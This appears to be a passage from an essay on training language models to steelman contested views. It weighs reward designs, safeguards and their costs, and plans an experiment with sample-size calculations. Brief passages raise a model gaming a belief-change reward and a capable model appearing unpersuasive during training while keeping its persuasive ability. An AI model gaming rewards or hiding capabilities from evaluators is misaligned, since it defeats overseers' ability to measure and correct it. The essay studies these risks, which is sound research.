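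The trained model's balance score rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%, according to a judge that wasn't used in the training. Like Anthropic's even-handedness scores, these scores don't measure how far readers' opinions move.

Rewarding a model for changing people's minds is even worse. Hackenburg's reward model, built to do this, made models more persuasive and less accurate. A developer who wants a model to steelman has no good reason to use this reward.

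The best choice is probably to reward recognition and comprehension together, and only for cases that are accurate and within a length limit. Multiplying the two scores would make it harder for a model to make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other. A case that scores 0.9 for recognition and 0.3 for comprehension has the same average as one that scores 0.6 for both, but their products are 0.27 and 0.36. The developer should still measure how much readers change their minds, but keep the results out of the reward so that the model has no incentive to game them.

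### What the safeguards cost

A good reward won't remove all the influence, so a developer might add other safeguards. The easiest is to train the model to argue only when asked, which is meant to lower *a*, the attempt rate. The training data should include ordinary questions with neutral answers, because Chang's model argued for conspiracy theories more often after training on arguments alone. But some users will never hear an objection they would have wanted to hear, and the model has to guess what people mean by ambiguous requests such as "why is rent control good?"

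A model can attribute an argument to a view's supporters in a few words, such as "supporters argue that". Such phrases would ruin a speech for a school debate, but a note above the speech would serve the same purpose. Attribution may not help much, since Velez's participants recognised the openly persuasive conversation as advocacy and it still shifted their views. Anyone who puts the text on a leaflet can also delete the attribution.

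Better evidence supports adding the other side's best replies. Rahman's participants changed their answers less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and more of the changes were towards the truth. But the replies make the answer longer, and some users won't want them. The replies should also come last, without a rebuttal, because O'Keefe found that messages that raise objections and then rebut them are more persuasive than one-sided ones.

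Limiting length reduces persuasion more reliably. In the contest with expert debaters, AI persuaders lost 4.2 points when held to roughly human speed and length. Limiting the number of turns should help too, at least in the short term, since conversations in Hackenburg's study were more persuasive than single messages. A developer could have the model write one text of fixed length and continue only if the user asks. But people said they learned less from the shorter messages, and some arguments take more space to explain.

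Fact-checking mainly limits persuasion towards falsehoods. In Costello's experiments, telling GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories but hardly changed its case against them. Checking takes time and computing power, and a faulty checker will sometimes remove true claims. Fact-checking also misses slanted emphasis. Phan and colleagues point out that a report saying a speech was well received but contained controversial claims leaves a different impression from one that gives the same two facts in reverse order.

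A developer could train the model to refuse targeted campaigns. The model would still write the case for rent control, but it would decline to produce a hundred versions of a leaflet for different groups of voters, each apparently from a neighbour. This would reduce the number of messages and the deception, but it wouldn't make each message much weaker, because personalisation added less than half a point in Hackenburg's experiments. Refusals would also affect honest campaigns that tailor their messages, and a campaigner could avoid them by splitting the job into requests that look harmless. Refusals also count against a model in the paired test that Anthropic uses, so a developer would have to accept a worse score or exclude these requests from the test.

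### Training a model to be correct but unpersuasive

A more ambitious proposal is to train a model to be good at finding the truth and bad at persuading people of anything false. It is meant for subjects such as moral philosophy, which have no answer key. If philosophers grade a model's arguments, training rewards arguments that sound right to them, and a sufficiently capable model might convince them of a serious mistake.

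The proposal is to train the model on questions with known answers and make the reward negative when the model is wrong. If 80% of graders approve an answer, the model earns 0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A wrong answer that convinces only 10% of graders earns −0.1. The developer hopes the model will learn a general tendency to be unconvincing when it is wrong, and that this tendency will carry over to questions nobody can check.

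We have little reason to be confident that it would carry over. The model might learn only to get the checkable questions right, which is useful but doesn't help with moral philosophy. It might learn to hedge about everything, including the evidence that vaccines work. A capable model might learn to look unpersuasive during training while keeping the ability to persuade. The model also can't hold back on a wrong answer unless it has some sign that the answer is wrong, and Wei's prosecutors got worse at recognising what they had made up as training went on.

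Some people would reject the aim of making models less persuasive. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that it is good when models persuade people with facts and evidence. If so, a less persuasive model would correct fewer mistakes. Stafford also describes the pessimistic view, in which each political side races to find facts that suit it and invents the ones it can't find.

In any case, the proposal is poorly suited to steelmanning. The dispute over rent control is partly about values, so a developer can't use an answer key to decide which side's persuasion to punish. Punishing persuasion on both sides would probably produce the hedging that Phan and colleagues warn about.

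On factual questions, a developer could pursue a more modest version of the proposal by measuring how much better a model is at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. In Costello's experiments, the difference for the standard GPT-4o was only 1 point (12.9 when arguing against conspiracy theories and 11.9 when arguing for them). When the model was instructed to be accurate, the difference was 6.4 points (11.0 and 4.6). A simple instruction may therefore achieve part of the proposal's goal.

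### The missing experiment

To find out whether steelman training makes a model more persuasive, researchers could make three copies of one base model. They would train one to steelman, train another to write equally long neutral explanations of the same subjects, and leave the third alone. The neutral copy is the important comparison because any extra training might make a model more fluent or better informed.

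The two trained copies should differ only in their task and its reward, with the same number of examples and the same amount of reinforcement learning. The training should include reinforcement learning because imitation barely increased persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments, so a test of imitation alone could be falsely reassuring. All the test topics should be new to the models.

The researchers would then measure four things:

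- **Recognition.** Supporters of each view rate cases by the three copies and by real supporters, without knowing who wrote them. If the steelman copy does no better than the others, the training has failed and the rest of the experiment can't answer the question.
- **Comprehension.** Readers answer new questions about the view after the text has disappeared.
- **Belief change.** All three copies get the same instruction to persuade. Half the participants hear the case for a policy and half hear the case against, and the researchers count movement towards the assigned side as positive, so that shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out.
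- **Unasked persuasion.** The copies answer ordinary questions, and people check a sample of the replies for arguments in either direction.

A control group would show how far each copy moves opinion overall, though comparing the copies doesn't require one. Chen and colleagues had control participants watch an unrelated video or look at a blank page. A conversation about an unrelated subject would be a closer match, because it also involves a chatbot and takes similar effort.

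### How many people it would take

Suppose *n* people talk to each copy, and σ is the standard deviation of their final opinions after adjusting for their initial ones. The standard error of the difference between two copies is then σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a study to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), which gives

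n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

If σ is 15 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 1-point difference takes

n = 2 × 225 × 7.84 / 1 = 3,528

people per copy, or about 10,600 for all three. At the $13 an hour that Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid, 15-minute sessions would cost about $34,000 before fees. A difference of 3.5 points, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in Hackenburg's study, takes only 3,528 / 3.5² = 288, or about 290 per copy.

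The 15 points are an assumption, and the number of people needed is sensitive to it. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points and initial and final opinions correlated at 0.8, adjusting for initial opinions would reduce the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. Researchers who didn't ask for initial opinions couldn't make this adjustment and would need about 9,800 people per copy. Since half of each group hears each side, the effect in one direction alone would have to be about 1.4 points to have the same chance of detection.

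Dalmiere and colleagues planned for a much larger effect. They expected a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, which would be about 5 points here, and calculated that they needed roughly 146 people in each of five groups. They took the 0.33 figure from a study of personalised persuasion, not one comparing training methods. They also found that the effect of training depended on people's initial attitudes, so the missing experiment should include people with a wide range of views and check whether the effect differs between them.

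More participants can't make up for too few training runs. Two models trained in the same way will differ by chance. If their persuasive effects varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the researchers trained each kind of copy three times, this variation alone would give the difference between the two kinds a standard error of √(2/3), or about 0.8 points. That is more than twice the 0.36 points that comes from sampling 3,528 people per copy. A pilot should therefore measure how much the runs vary before the researchers recruit 10,000 people.

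Unasked persuasion is cheaper to test, since simulated users can ask the questions. Detecting a rise in the attempt rate from 2% to 4% would take

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

conversations per copy.

### What would count as transfer

The researchers should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, because four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. For capability, the main comparison is between the steelman copy and the neutral copy when the task is to persuade. Steelmanning has transferred to persuasion if the steelman copy changes people's views more on the new subjects and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated to allow for variation between training runs, excludes zero.

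If both trained copies are more persuasive than the untrained one by the same amount, the cause is probably extra practice at writing about policy, not steelmanning. If the steelman copy is no more persuasive but argues more often when nobody has asked, the training has changed its propensity to persuade, not its capability.

There could be some transfer even if the result isn't significant. With 3,528 people per copy and little variation between runs, the confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would rule out a 1-point effect in either direction. An estimate of 0.5 would give an interval from −0.2 to 1.2, which includes both zero and effects that a developer might care about.

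Even clear evidence of transfer wouldn't automatically be a reason to stop the training. If some of the test topics have known answers, the researchers can check whether the steelman copy's advantage appears only when it argues for the truth. A developer might be happy to keep that advantage, but not one that is just as large for false claims.
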